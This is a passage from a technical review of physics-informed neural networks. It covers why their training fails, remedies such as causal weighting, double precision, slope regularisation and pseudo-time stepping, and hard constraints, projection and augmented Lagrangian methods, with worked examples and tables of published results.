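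An idealised calculation makes it plausible that the initial value spreads slowly. Along a path that moves with the wave, the true solution is constant and the residual is the rate of change of $u$. If gradient descent could change the function freely at every point, reducing the squared residual would make $u$ evolve along the path according to the heat equation. The initial value would spread like heat along a rod, so a path five times as long would take 25 times as long to correct. A network does not change its values so freely, but the calculation fits the next experiment.

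Penwarden, Jagtap and colleagues (2023), in *A unified scalable framework for causal sweeping strategies for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained a network that solved a convection problem up to time 1. The loss dropped sharply after about 7,500 iterations, when the correct region reached the end of the time interval. When they extended the interval to time 5 and increased the number of points in proportion, the wave faded to zero and training stopped there. Fading is cheap on long intervals. The function

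$$\left(1-\frac tT\right)\sin(x-50t)$$

has the correct initial values, a mean squared residual of $1/(2T^2)$ and a relative error of 58% for every $T$. Its loss is 0.5 for $T=1$ but only 0.02 for $T=5$. In a window of length 0.1 it would be 50, which helps to explain why short windows work.

Penwarden and colleagues argued that earlier work had grouped several different problems as "failure modes". With 2,500 collocation points instead of 10,000, the wave stopped abruptly even on the short interval. In another test on the short interval, a run that had not finished after 2,500 iterations succeeded when they allowed 10,000. It also succeeded within 2,500 iterations when they prescribed the values at the two ends instead of only requiring them to be equal. But when they trained several networks at once, each on part of the interval, extra iterations hardly helped because the later networks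 had already settled on zero.

Several remedies make training follow the order of time. Causal weighting reduces the weight on later times until the earlier residuals are small. If $L_i$ is the average squared residual at time $t_i$ and there are $M$ times, the equation's loss becomes

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\exp\Bigl(-\epsilon\sum_{k<i}L_k\Bigr)L_i.$$

With $\epsilon=1$, a time has a weight of 0.007 if the losses at earlier times add up to 5, and 0.90 if they add up to 0.1. Causal weighting still needs the initial condition to be firmly enforced, because a network that outputs zero everywhere has no residual and gives every time a weight of 1. Penwarden and colleagues note that results are sensitive to $\epsilon$. Users therefore repeat training with different values. The software also keeps computing residuals at late times that hardly affect the loss. *Towards solving General Relativity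 with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) combines causal weighting with time windows and freshly drawn points.

Daw and colleagues addressed the barrier itself by changing how collocation points are sampled. Their R3 method keeps points where the residual is high until it falls, and replaces the others with new random points, so the total number stays the same. In their tests, R3 reached correct solutions with fewer points than the alternatives.

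### Fixed points

The zero function is an example of a fixed point, a state in which a system does not change over time. A function that stays at a fixed point satisfies the differential equation exactly, so its equation loss is zero even if its initial value is wrong. A network that comes close to such a function during training may therefore get stuck there.

The reaction equation

$$u_t=5u(1-u)$$

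has fixed points at 0 and 1. A small positive value grows away from 0 and approaches 1, so 0 is unstable and 1 is stable. Mathematicians determine this from the derivative of the right side, $5(1-2u)$, which is $5$ at 0 and $-5$ at 1. In the experiments of Krishnapriyan and colleagues, networks trained on this equation often returned values close to zero everywhere, although a real system disturbed slightly from zero would leave it.

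*Regularizing PINNs against Unstable Fixed Points* (2026), from the Signal Processing and Speech Communication Laboratory at Graz University of Technology, adds a penalty for such candidates. For a system of several equations, the software linearises the system at the candidate's values and computes the eigenvalues, which give the growth rates of small disturbances. It then penalises positive eigenvalues. The laboratory tested this on the van der Pol oscillator, which moves in a repeating cycle and has an unstable fixed point at the origin. From 20 random initial conditions, every candidate trained without the penalty ended at the origin, while those trained with it agreed with the equation.

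This is good evidence that attraction to unstable fixed points causes some failures, but that attraction cannot fully explain the convection failure. Under the convection equation, a small disturbance of the zero function neither grows nor decays, so a penalty on instability has no effect. The penalty can also discourage correct values. In the usual reaction benchmark, the true solution near the edges of the region stays below 0.05 at all times, close to the unstable state 0.

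### Insufficient arithmetic precision

*FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) challenged the idea that the optimiser is trapped in a local minimum. Neural networks usually run in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits, compared with about sixteen in double precision. The L-BFGS optimiser in the machine-learning library PyTorch stops when successive changes fall below $10^{-7}$, while single-precision numbers near 1 are spaced about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ apart. Rounding can therefore erase small but useful changes, and the software then treats training as finished.

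To test this, Xu and colleagues took a network that had stopped at a wrong solution of the convection equation and trained it for 2,000 more iterations in double precision. The loss fell slightly further, without first rising, and the error fell steeply. If a high barrier in the loss had separated the wrong solution from the right one, the loss should have risen before falling.

The convection equation is linear, which gives another reason to doubt such a barrier. If $v$ is a wrong function and $u$ is the true solution, every residual of the blend $(1-s)v + su$ is $1-s$ times that of $v$. The blend's loss is therefore $(1-s)^2$ times the loss of $v$, and it falls steadily as $s$ goes from 0 to 1. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent these blends, so its form can still create obstacles.

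On a grid of 101 by 101 points, double precision reduced the average relative error from 69% to 0.6% for the convection equation, from 27% to 0.8% for the wave equation, from 98% to 2.7% for the reaction equation, and from 97% to 1.6% for the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate. Xu and colleagues concluded that the known failures occur because training stops too early. Their experiment strongly supports this for the runs they resumed, but the grid was also very dense.

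### Overfitting to the collocation points

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, tested whether double precision still works with fewer points. They used the wave equation

$$u_{tt}-4u_{xx}=0$$

with a starting shape made of two sine waves. Xu and colleagues had solved it on 10,201 points, but on a grid of 12 by 12, or 144 points, double-precision training failed. The residual had dips at the collocation points and was large between them. Adding a regularisation term made training succeed on the same 144 points, so the small grid contained enough information to find the solution.

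Their regulariser penalises the slope of the residual. For the equation term, the loss becomes the average of

$$r^2+\frac{\lambda_r}{2}\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2$$

over the collocation points, with similar additions for the boundary and initial terms. A residual with a small value and a small slope at a point also stays small nearby, unless it bends sharply. The penalty makes the false solutions of the sampled loss harder to reach, although it does not remove them all. For the decay equation with ten evenly spaced points, adding any multiple of $\sin^4(10\pi t)$ leaves both the residual and its slope unchanged at every point.

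Andersen and Matsubara also compared the training loss, measured at the collocation points, with a test loss measured at 10,000 random points not used in training. In a failed single-precision run on convection, the training loss fell to about 0.1 while the test loss stayed large. With the slope penalty, both losses fell together. The penalty on squared weights discussed earlier (ridge, or weight decay) also prevented the failure but needed more iterations.

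Combining double precision with the slope penalty gave lower errors than double precision alone. The table lists relative root-mean-square errors and total numbers of training points.

| Equation | Double precision alone | Points | With slope penalty | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 0.72% | 10,403 | 0.0005% | 800 |
| Reaction | 5.0% | 10,403 | 0.003% | 456 |
| Wave | 0.81% | 10,504 | 0.04% | 444 |
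| Allen–Cahn | 5.5% | 10,504 | 0.04% | 4,396 |

The left-hand figures come from Xu and colleagues, who used a different network and training run, so the table does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The wave experiment on 144 points isolates that effect, and it is the clearest evidence that precision is not enough.

The failed convection run had overfitted, but it was also incompletely optimised. Andersen and Matsubara describe it as a successful optimisation to a nearly global minimum, which is hard to accept when its training loss was 0.1. The zero function has a loss of only 0.5, and their own regularised run reached about $4\times10^{-11}$ on the same grid, at a nearly correct solution.

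The same may be true of the failed runs on the dense grid. For the convection equation, errors along a path accumulate only from the residual and do not grow on their own. If the values at the two ends agree exactly and the loss terms have equal weight, the relative error is at most twice the square root of the loss over the whole region. The average training loss of Xu and colleagues' failed runs was 0.0133, which would limit the error to 23%, but the root-mean-square error was 76%. The excess must come from residuals between grid points or from mismatches at the ends, which a path crosses about eight times. The dense grid therefore does not rule out overfitting in these runs, although further optimisation could still repair it.

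Overfitting and failed propagation can also describe the same event. The zero function satisfies the equation exactly, so the network has to violate the equation mainly in the strip between the correct wave and the zero region. If the residual dips at the collocation points inside that strip, the violation adds little to the loss and can persist. *Integral regularization PINNs for evolution equations* (2025) describes a similar case, in which large residuals between points in the first half of the time interval prevented a correct solution even though the later residuals were small. Denser sampling, retained points and regularisation all increase the loss from such a violation.

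For Allen–Cahn, by contrast, Andersen and Matsubara found that the training and test losses stalled together at a high level in single precision on 4,096 grid points. Double precision solved the problem without regularisation, as one would expect if the difficulty lay in optimisation. The test loss rose later in that run, so overfitting appeared after the network had found a good solution.

### A matched comparison of remedies

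The conclusions of these experiments are hard to compare because their networks, grids and training times differ. In *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, He and Yuan (2026) tested several remedies on the same equations with matched random starts, or seeds. They fixed their main evaluation rules in advance and counted a run as successful if its relative error was below 0.05.

They tested an ordinary network and a state-space network, which processes a short sequence of consecutive times together. Overlapping sequences predict the same moment more than once, so an agreement term in the loss penalises differences between these predictions. The table gives the errors for convection at speed 50, with five seeds for each method.

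| Network and loss | Precision | Errors for the five seeds | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Single | 1.005, 0.896, 0.806, 0.914, 0.800 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Double | 0.080, 0.738, 0.077, 0.045, 0.052 | 1 |
| State-space, no agreement term | Single | 2.027, 1.361, 1.188, 1.327, 1.372 | 0 |
| State-space, no agreement term | Double | 1.312, 1.400, 1.298, 1.238, 1.326 | 0 |
| State-space, agreement term | Single | 0.011, 0.0498, 0.549, 0.386, 0.904 | 2 |
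| State-space, agreement term | Double | 0.006, 1.287, 0.005, 0.168, 0.026 | 3 |

That network's successes come from the agreement term rather than the state-space design. A separate single-precision test that varied the term's weight produced no successes at 0, 100 or 300, two at 1,000 and three at 3,000.

The number of successes understates how much double precision helped. On the ordinary network, it lowered the median error from 0.896 to 0.077, and four of the five runs ended at about 0.08 or lower. The agreement term in single precision had more successes but a median error of 0.386. On the reaction equation, double precision brought all five ordinary networks below 0.07, although only one met the 0.05 limit. On convection, however, the state-space network without the agreement term failed with all five seeds even in double precision. These results support Xu and colleagues' view that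 precision matters, but not their claim that it is sufficient.

He and Yuan also varied the stopping tolerance, using a different training program that called the optimiser repeatedly. With the usual tolerance of $10^{-7}$, the median error on convection was about 1.0 in both precisions. Tightening it to $10^{-9}$ lowered the median to 0.72 in single precision and 0.31 in double precision, but only one run in five succeeded in each case. In double precision, training took about 20 times as long. Early stopping therefore explains part of the error in these runs, but something else kept most of them from succeeding.

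The effect of precision also varied between seeds. With the agreement term, switching to double precision reduced one run's error from 0.549 to 0.005 but raised another's from 0.0498 to 1.287. On the wave equation, six of ten double-precision runs succeeded, compared with four in single precision, but the difference was not statistically significant. Five or ten seeds are too few to rank the remedies precisely, but enough to show that a remedy that works on one seed may not work on another.

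### Pseudo-time stepping

Wang, Koohy and colleagues (2026) argue in *When PINNs Go Wrong* that the fault lies in the sampled loss, which can admit trivial or false solutions during training, so better optimisation alone is not a reliable fix. This agrees with the theorems on sampled losses and is close to the overfitting account. To address the problem, they combine new collocation points with pseudo-time stepping, an older method for solving equations gradually.

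The method introduces an artificial time $\tau$, which has nothing to do with the physical time $t$. Write the equation as $\mathcal N[u]=0$ and let the candidate evolve according to

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial\tau}=\mathcal N[u].$$

If the candidate stops changing, it satisfies the original equation. *TSONN* (Cao and Zhang, 2023) turned this into a training algorithm for neural networks. One version, with newly drawn points added, works as follows.

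1. Save a frozen copy of the current network, $u_n$.
2. Draw new collocation points.
3. For a fixed number of optimiser steps, adjust the network $u_\theta$ to reduce the average of

$$\left(\frac{u_\theta-u_n}{\Delta\tau}-\mathcal N[u_\theta]\right)^2$$

   at these points, together with the usual boundary and initial terms.

4. Return to the first step, until the network hardly changes between rounds.

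The first fraction discourages large changes from the frozen copy. When the network stops changing, the fraction vanishes and only the ordinary residual remains. If the step size $\Delta\tau$ is very large, the fraction is negligible from the start and the method becomes an ordinary PINN.

The decay equation shows how this can remove a false solution. Recall the function that starts at 1, drops to 0 before the first collocation point at $t=0.1$ and stays there. Taking $\mathcal N[u]=-(u_t+u)$ gives

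$$u_\tau+u_t=-u.$$

This equation carries the function to the right at speed 1 while shrinking it. The condition $u=1$ at $t=0$ continually supplies correct values from the left. If the network follows the artificial evolution accurately, it equals $e^{-t}$ for all $t<\tau$, and the false drop moves to the right and leaves the interval shortly after $\tau=1$. Similarly, the convection equation would carry the correct wave from the initial condition through the whole region.

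With fixed points, this correction may never begin. The false function has zero residual at all ten points, and the frozen copy agrees with the network there, so the new loss is also zero. Ten random points usually miss a drop of width 0.01, but if they are redrawn each round, there is a 99% chance that at least one lands inside the drop within 50 rounds. The loss is then no longer zero, and the next step pushes the drop to the right.

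Pseudo-time stepping uses the sign of the residual to determine the direction of change, so the user has to write the equation with the correct sign. With the opposite sign, the drop would move left and no correct values would enter from $t=0$. An ordinary squared residual discards the sign, as in the eikonal example.

Cao and Zhang instead attribute the success of pseudo-time stepping to splitting one difficult optimisation into a series of easier ones. They tested it on smooth flow around a cylinder. An ordinary PINN's loss fell for a few hundred iterations and then barely changed, and the computed flow near the cylinder was wrong. Pseudo-time stepping found the correct flow with $\Delta\tau$ of 10 or less, but with $\Delta\tau=100$ it failed in nearly the same way as the ordinary PINN. They used a fixed mesh, so the method cannot have succeeded by exposing false solutions at new points.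 Easier optimisation is the more likely reason in this case, though both benefits may occur in other problems. *SPARK* (2026), which applies the method to steady fluid flow, uses it mainly to prevent sudden jumps early in training.

Choosing $\Delta\tau$ remains difficult because a large step restores the original problem and a small one slows training. Wang, Koohy and colleagues found that the training loss is not a reliable guide, as expected when false solutions also have small losses. Their adaptive version estimates how strongly the residual responds to small changes in the network's output and chooses the largest step that keeps the evolution locally stable. They report better accuracy and reliability on a range of equations without tuning the step for each one.

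### How to tell the failures apart

A user without the exact solution can compare the average loss at the training points with the average loss at a large set of fresh random points, including some on the boundary and at the initial time.

| Training loss | Loss at fresh points | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Similarly high | Optimisation has stalled | Double precision, a stricter stopping rule, a curriculum or time windows |
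| Low | High | The network has overfitted the sampled points | More or newly drawn points, regularisation |
| Low | Low | The solution may be correct | Tests for uniqueness and a stability estimate |

By this test, the single-precision Allen–Cahn run was a failure of optimisation, while the double-precision wave run on 144 points was much closer to a successful optimisation of the wrong objective. Convection runs can fail in both ways, because some failed networks have a large residual between the training points and can still reach a much lower training loss if optimisation continues. Whether a loss counts as high depends on the problem, so it helps to compare it with the loss of a trivial candidate, such as 0.5 for the zero function in the convection problem.

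The comparison takes little computation and would have exposed many published failures, but it cannot detect a second exact solution, which has zero loss at every point. It can also miss a very narrow barrier. If a barrier occupies one ten-thousandth of the region, 10,000 random points will all miss it about 37% of the time. Checking the largest residuals as well as the average helps only if at least one point lands in the barrier. If the training program already draws new points at every step, the two losses will usually agree whether or not the solution is correct.

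A small error at every moment can also build up over a long interval. The fading wave from earlier, stretched over a time of $T=100$, has a loss of 0.00005 at both training and fresh points, but its relative error is 58%.

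## Do hard constraints or adaptive multipliers work better than fixed penalties?

Most of the remedies in the previous section left the loss as a sum of squared residuals with weights fixed in advance. The optimiser can lower such a sum by violating one condition more in order to violate another less. This is why the candidate $c(1-t)$ for the decay equation settled at $c\approx0.706$, although the initial condition required $c=1$.

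If the network could bring every residual to zero, all positive weights would give the same minimisers, because a weighted sum of squares is zero only when each term is zero. Real networks leave some residual because they have finitely many units and are trained for a finite time. The weights then determine which conditions the trained network breaks and by how much, so choosing them is part of specifying the solution.

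### An optimum that no fixed weight finds

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed weighted sum is the wrong default when a condition must be met. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, here 0.5. The cosine falls as $x$ increases, so the best permitted value is the largest one, $x=\pi/6\approx0.524$.

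A fixed penalty turns this into minimising

$$\cos x+c\sin x$$

for some weight $c\ge0$. On this interval the curve is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one of the two ends. It equals 1 at $x=0$ and $c$ at $x=\pi/2$. With $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. With $c$ above 1 it is at 0, which respects the limit but has the worst possible cosine. At $c=1$ the two ends tie. The weight $c\approx0.577$ does make the curve level at $\pi/6$, but that point is the top of the arch.

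Fixed weights are justified in convex problems, where the objective and the inequality constraints curve upwards and the equality constraints are linear. If the constrained solution has a Lagrange multiplier, that solution also minimises the weighted sum when the multiplier is used as the weight. But the user has to know the multiplier in advance, and neural networks generally make the problem non-convex, even when the differential equation is linear.

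The example only partly applies to PINNs. Its penalty applies to the sine itself, even when the limit holds, whereas a PINN penalises the squared violation. Ramirez and colleagues' criticism exempts classical methods that penalise violations. If the penalty is $c$ times the square of the excess over 0.5, the minimum is at $\sin x\approx0.531$ for $c=10$ and at about 0.503 for $c=100$. A large weight gets close to the right answer but never reaches it exactly.

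Finding a suitable weight for a fixed penalty can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier on two equally large groups of points and required it to assign at least 70% of all points to one class. Only half the points belong in that class, so the best possible accuracy is 80%. Of the 19 positive weights they tried between 0.0001 and 100, only one gave a useful compromise, with 76% of points in the class and 74% accuracy. Smaller weights left the share near 50%, and larger ones put almost every point in the class. When they used a multiplier that changed during training, every update speed they tried from 0.00215 to 100 gave a share within 0.25 percentage points of the target and an accuracy of about 80%. Part of this advantage may arise because the multiplier was updated using the actual share, while the fixed penalty had to use a smooth substitute.

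In another test, they searched for a penalty weight that would remove about half of a network's connections. The search took seven runs, two initial ones and five to narrow down the weight, whereas a method with multipliers can reach the target in one. They measured that multipliers lengthened a single run by 1.6% to 5.2%.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties rather than constraints for preferences without a clear threshold, such as keeping a network's weights small. They also acknowledge that constrained problems can be harder to solve, and that a model can meet a constraint on its training data but break it on new data.

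### Why breaking an identity lowers the residual

The matched pairs of Musah from the first section show the trade-off in trained PINNs: in 53 of 64, the penalised network broke the identity but had a lower equation residual than its partner with the identity built in. Musah explains this with a simple inequality. Let $R$ be the equation's residual. The penalised network can represent every function that satisfies the identity, and many others besides, so

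$$\min_{\text{all functions}}\lVert R\rVert^2\;\le\;\min_{\text{identity holds}}\lVert R\rVert^2.$$

One should therefore expect a lower residual when the penalty for breaking the identity is small, and in these pairs its weight was only 0.001. The inequality compares the best possible networks, so it does not predict how often trained networks will show the effect. It occurred in 23 of 32 pairs for a Poisson equation and in 30 of 32 for a form of Burgers' equation. Musah also tried six kinds of network on the Burgers problem and found the effect in 46 of 48 pairs, so the equation seems to matter more than the type of network.

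On the first benchmark, a steady swirling flow in a disk, Musah also tried a weight of 1. The penalised network then lost its residual advantage, with an equation residual more than ten times that of the network with the built-in identity. The penalised network also still broke the identity by more than the permitted amount. Musah did not determine how large the weight must be for the residual to be a safe basis for comparison.

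### Building a condition into the network

A hard constraint removes the trade-off for the condition it covers. Lagaris and colleagues' form $1+tN(t)$ is a special case of

$$u(x)=G(x)+D(x)\,N(x),$$

where $N$ is the network, $G$ is any function with the prescribed boundary values, and $D$ is zero on the boundary and non-zero inside. To require $u(0)=2$ and $u(1)=5$, for example, one can take $G=2+3x$ and $D=x(1-x)$. The boundary term then disappears from the loss, along with its weight.

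Similar forms fix other conditions. The expression $u_0+t\,v_0+t^2N(t)$ starts at position $u_0$ with velocity $v_0$ for any network output $N(t)$. For the convection equation, the network can take $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$, so that the solution has equal values at 0 and $2\pi$, as required. *Reliability-Aware Hard–Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Learning* (2026) uses both kinds of construction. That paper and *Adaptive Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (2026) both keep the equation itself in the loss as a penalty.

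On complicated shapes, $D$ is harder to construct. The distance to the nearest edge seems a natural choice, but it has sharp ridges. Rowan, Maute and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary condition enforcement with PINNs*, demonstrated the problem on the interval from 0 to 1, where this distance has a corner in the middle. They rounded off the corner by different amounts and trained a network on $u''+f=0$. With the two gentler roundings the network found the solution, but with the sharpest one training stalled at a high loss. The product rule explains why:

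$$(DN)''=D''N+2D'N'+DN''.$$

At the centre, $D''$ is about $-316$ in the sharpest case and about $-6$ in the gentlest. The true solution is smooth there, so the network must develop a matching bend to cancel the spike in $D''$.

Building prescribed slopes at the boundary into the solution takes more computation than building in prescribed values. One construction uses two networks and puts a derivative of the first into the formula for $u$, so a second-order equation requires third derivatives of that network. On a one-dimensional test, Rowan and colleagues found the solution with both this construction and an ordinary penalty, but training took 27 seconds with the construction and 7 seconds with the penalty.

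Hard constraints are not always more accurate, either. *Exact Boundary Enforcement Along Implicit Geometries for Physics-Informed, Deep Learning Problems* (Rucker and Erickson, 2026) compared mixtures of hard and soft boundary constraints for waves in an elastic material. Training was fastest when every boundary was hard, but the error was lowest when every boundary was soft. A form that guarantees the boundary values may make the equation harder to fit inside the region.

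### Projection onto the permitted set

Projection enforces a constraint during training instead of through the form of the model. After each optimiser step, the algorithm replaces the result with the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. In the cosine example, gradient steps move $x$ to the right, and projection moves it back whenever it passes $\pi/6$. From any start above 0, this finds the exact answer, which no fixed weight can do.

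Projection works well when the nearest permitted point is easy to compute, as when a number must stay between two limits. The boundary condition of a PINN restricts the network's output, but the optimiser changes the network's parameters. The parameter settings that give the right boundary values form a complicated set, and finding the nearest one would itself be a difficult optimisation problem. Ramirez and colleagues therefore recommend projection only for constraints whose structure makes the nearest permitted point easy to compute.

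### Lagrange multipliers and the augmented Lagrangian

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that changes during training according to the violation. For the cosine example, the function to optimise is

$$L(x,\lambda)=\cos x+\lambda\,(\sin x-0.5),\qquad \lambda\ge0.$$

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It moves $x$ in the direction that lowers $L$, and then updates the multiplier by gradient ascent:

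$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\sin x-0.5)\bigr).$$

The multiplier grows while the sine exceeds the limit and shrinks while it is below the limit. The user chooses the limit and the update speed $\eta$, but not the final weight. Engineers also use such multipliers in safe reinforcement learning and in training language models.

On this example the basic method never settles. For any fixed multiplier $\lambda$ the curve is still an arch, so $x$ moves towards $\pi/2$ when $\lambda$ is small. The violation there raises $\lambda$ until $x$ moves back towards 0. Then $\lambda$ falls again and the cycle repeats.

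The augmented Lagrangian method stops these oscillations by adding a squared penalty, $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(\sin x-0.5)^2$. With the correct multiplier, the curvature of the whole expression at $\pi/6$ is $-1.155+0.75\mu$, which is positive for $\mu$ above about 1.54. This turns $\pi/6$ from a local maximum into a local minimum. Ramirez and colleagues tested eight limits between 0.1 and 0.8, using an equivalent update rule, and found the correct $x$ each time.

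The decay example shows why the squared penalty does not need a huge weight. The equation term for $c(1-t)$ is $\tfrac5{12}c^2$ and the constraint is $c-1=0$. With $\mu=2$, the method minimises

$$\tfrac5{12}c^2+\lambda(c-1)+(c-1)^2,$$

then adds $2(c-1)$ to $\lambda$ and repeats.

| Round | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Best $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.706 |
| 2 | −0.588 | 0.913 |
| 3 | −0.761 | 0.975 |
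| 4 | −0.812 | 0.993 |

The first round gives the same answer as the fixed penalty. The multiplier then approaches $-5/6$, the value at which it balances the pull of the equation term, and $c$ approaches 1. To reach $c = 0.993$ with a fixed penalty, the weight on $(c-1)^2$ would need to be about 55 instead of 1.

### The augmented Lagrangian method for PINNs

Basir and Senocak brought this method to PINNs under the name physics and equality constrained artificial neural networks (PECANNs). PECANNs minimise the mean squared equation residual $J$, with the boundary and initial conditions as constraints. In *Conditionally adaptive augmented Lagrangian method for physics-informed learning* (Hu, Basir and Senocak, 2025), each type of condition has a violation $C_i$, a multiplier $\lambda_i$ and a penalty parameter $\mu_i$.

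1. Set all multipliers and penalty parameters to 1.
2. Train the network to reduce

$$J+\sum_i\Bigl(\lambda_iC_i+\frac{\mu_i}{2}C_i^2\Bigr).$$

3. Whenever this loss falls by less than 0.1% in one step, add $\mu_iC_i$ to each multiplier and update the penalty parameters.
4. Continue training with the new values.

The violation $C_i$ is usually the mean squared mismatch. *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022) describes the original method as also using squared mismatches, with one multiplier for each boundary point. Squaring weakens the link with the theory. A squared mismatch is never negative, so the multiplier can only grow, and $\lambda_iC_i$ is an ordinary PINN penalty whose weight rises during training. In the decay example, $(c-1)^2$ has zero slope at $c=1$, so no finite multiplier could offset the slope of the equation term and keep $c$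 at 1. Squaring matters less when the network can match the boundary values and also make the equation residual nearly zero, because the equation term then does little to move the network away from those values.

How fast the penalties grow has a large effect. Hu and colleagues compared three rules for updating them on Burgers' equation without viscosity. The starting values were $-0.2$ on the left and $0.4$ on the right, so the correct solution is a rarefaction. The table gives the mean relative errors over five runs.

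| Rule for the penalty parameter | Coarse grid | Fine grid |
|---|---|---|
| Double it at every step | 20.0% | 16.6% |
| Double it when the violation has not fallen | 26.1% | 9.9% |
| Adapt it separately for each condition | 2.9% | 1.9% |

Repeated doubling takes the parameter from 1 to its cap of 10,000 in 14 steps, when the network has hardly begun to fit the equation. The adaptive rule waits until progress slows and then sets

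$$\mu_i\;\leftarrow\;\max\left(\mu_i,\;\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\bar v_i}}\right),$$

where $\bar v_i$ is a running average of $C_i^2$. A smaller violation thus allows a larger penalty parameter. Once the second term in the brackets is the larger one, each update adds roughly $\eta$ to the multiplier, however small the violation has become.

An earlier paper, *An adaptive augmented Lagrangian method* (2023), introduced separate parameters because a single shared parameter worked poorly for different kinds of conditions. The method still has settings to choose, such as $\eta$. On a Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves, Hu and colleagues obtained a mean error of 3.4% with $\eta=0.01$ and 0.8% with $\eta=1$ after the same number of steps.

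### Comparing the methods

Rowan and colleagues compared several ways of enforcing boundary values on one problem, steady heat conduction in a disk. For each method, they trained a network with two layers of 25 units for 10,000 steps. One method, learning-rate annealing, regularly resets the boundary weight to keep the gradients of the two loss terms similar in size. Another, self-adaptive weighting, gives each boundary point its own weight, which grows as long as the network misses the prescribed value.

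| Method | Error inside the disk | Error on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 1 | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| Fixed weight of 100 | 0.48% | 0.56% |
| Learning-rate annealing | 1.8% | 0.90% |
| Self-adaptive weights | 0.29% | 0.87% |
| Multipliers without the squared penalty | 320% | 380% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.12% | 0.14% |

The augmented Lagrangian method was the most accurate, but the fixed weight of 100 was better than annealing on both measures, so adaptive methods do not always beat a well-chosen fixed weight. Their main advantage is that the user does not have to find that weight, which is hard without knowing the solution. Rowan and colleagues found that multipliers without the squared penalty kept oscillating and had not converged after 30,000 steps with any of the settings they tried. Their augmented version used signed mismatches, as in the worked example above.

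They then tested the two methods they considered most practical, the augmented Lagrangian and annealing, on three-dimensional shapes. The augmented Lagrangian's error was 0.51% inside a branching tube, 0.53% inside a table-shaped object and 0.51% inside a pipe of varying width. Annealing's errors on the same shapes were 2.9%, 0.74% and 1.1%. Both methods ran for the same number of steps on each shape, and their running times were similar except on the table-shaped object, where annealing took about a quarter longer.

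Even these constraints hold only approximately. On the branching tube, the method applied a multiplier at each of 33,160 boundary points, but the network had only 1,080 parameters, and the final boundary error was 0.89%. On the disk problem, Rowan and colleagues also tried conventional constrained optimisers, which drove the boundary mismatch to zero with up to 150 boundary points. But the equation loss stayed high once there were more than a few points, so enforcing one condition can make the others harder to satisfy.

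In these tests, the augmented Lagrangian worked better than the other adaptive methods for boundary values on complicated shapes, although the researchers who ran them do not regard the results as definitive. On simple shapes with smooth boundary values, a hard constraint is easier to use and leaves no boundary error. Fixed weights are still reasonable when a good value can be found in a few tries and small violations are acceptable.

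### Satisfied constraints and wrong solutions

None of these methods ensures that the constraints are enough to exclude wrong solutions. The fading wave in the previous section has exactly the right starting values, so building those values into the network would not exclude it. The upside-down solution of the eikonal equation also has the correct boundary values.

Multipliers act only where the software measures a violation. *Primal-Dual Inexact Newton-MR for Nonconvex Optimization with Equality Constraints* (2026), for example, minimises a PINN's equation residual subject to boundary conditions at sampled points. *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning* (2024) constrains the worst violations and draws new points where the loss is large. Training a sufficiently flexible network with multipliers can approximate the constrained solution to such problems, but the paper notes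 that this result does not hold for fixed collocation points.

Hu and colleagues encountered the problem on a Poisson equation whose solution combines one slow wave with 25 small, rapid ones. With 128 collocation points, each rapid wave had only about five. The best network trained on these points matched the boundary values to within about $10^{-5}$ and had a lower equation loss than the best networks trained on 256 or 512 points, but its error was 0.9%, compared with 0.1% for the other two. The average error over repeated runs fell from 137% with 128 points to 3.7% with 512.

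Basir reports a more severe case, in which the solution drops from 0.5 to $-0.5$ almost immediately after the left boundary. The original PECANN met both boundary values but missed the solution. Basir then gave the network a second output for the flux, which reduced the equation to first-order equations, and used adaptive multipliers. The relative error fell to 0.003%. But the 2,048 collocation points were about 0.0005 apart, and the whole drop occurs within 0.00001. A function with the same drop between any other two neighbouring points also satisfies every sampled condition, so the success must depend partly on which of these functions training finds.

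Musah proposes comparing equation residuals only among networks that satisfy the identity, have the right boundary values and make a certain integral equal zero. To test these three checks on the swirling flow, Musah added a term to the loss that pulled the swirl towards four chosen places. The resulting flow had an enstrophy, a measure of the total amount of swirl, of 0.601. Without the force that drives the flow, the same procedure gave 0.569. Both networks passed every check, even though about 95% of the swirl remained without the force that should have produced it.

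The checks also omit a boundary condition. In the disk problem as Musah states it, one can add any constant to the swirl of the circular solution and still satisfy the equation, the identity and the stated boundary condition exactly. The reference solver avoids this by setting the swirl to zero outside the disk, but none of the three checks includes that condition, so a network could pass them all and still represent any of infinitely many flows.

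## When can a small residual be turned into a proof?

The training methods described so far can make a small error more likely, but none of them guarantees it for any particular trained network. Mathematicians can sometimes prove afterwards that a network's error is small. To do so, they need a bound on the network's residual that holds at every point of the region, and a theorem that a residual that small implies a true solution within a known distance of the network's output.

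### A guaranteed root near 1.4

An equation for a single number shows how such a theorem works. Suppose someone wants to solve $x^2=2$ and guesses 1.4. With $F(x)=x^2-2$, the residual is $F(1.4)=-0.04$ and the derivative is $2.8$. If the curve were a straight line with that slope, the root would lie $0.04/2.8\approx0.0143$ to the right of the guess. The curve bends, but by a known amount, since its slope changes by exactly 2 per unit of $x$.

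The Newton–Kantorovich theorem turns these facts into a proof. In the form that *Rigorous Validation of Cusp Bifurcations of Stationary Periodic Patterns* (2026) gives, it uses an approximate inverse $A$ of the derivative, here $1/2.8$, and three numbers:

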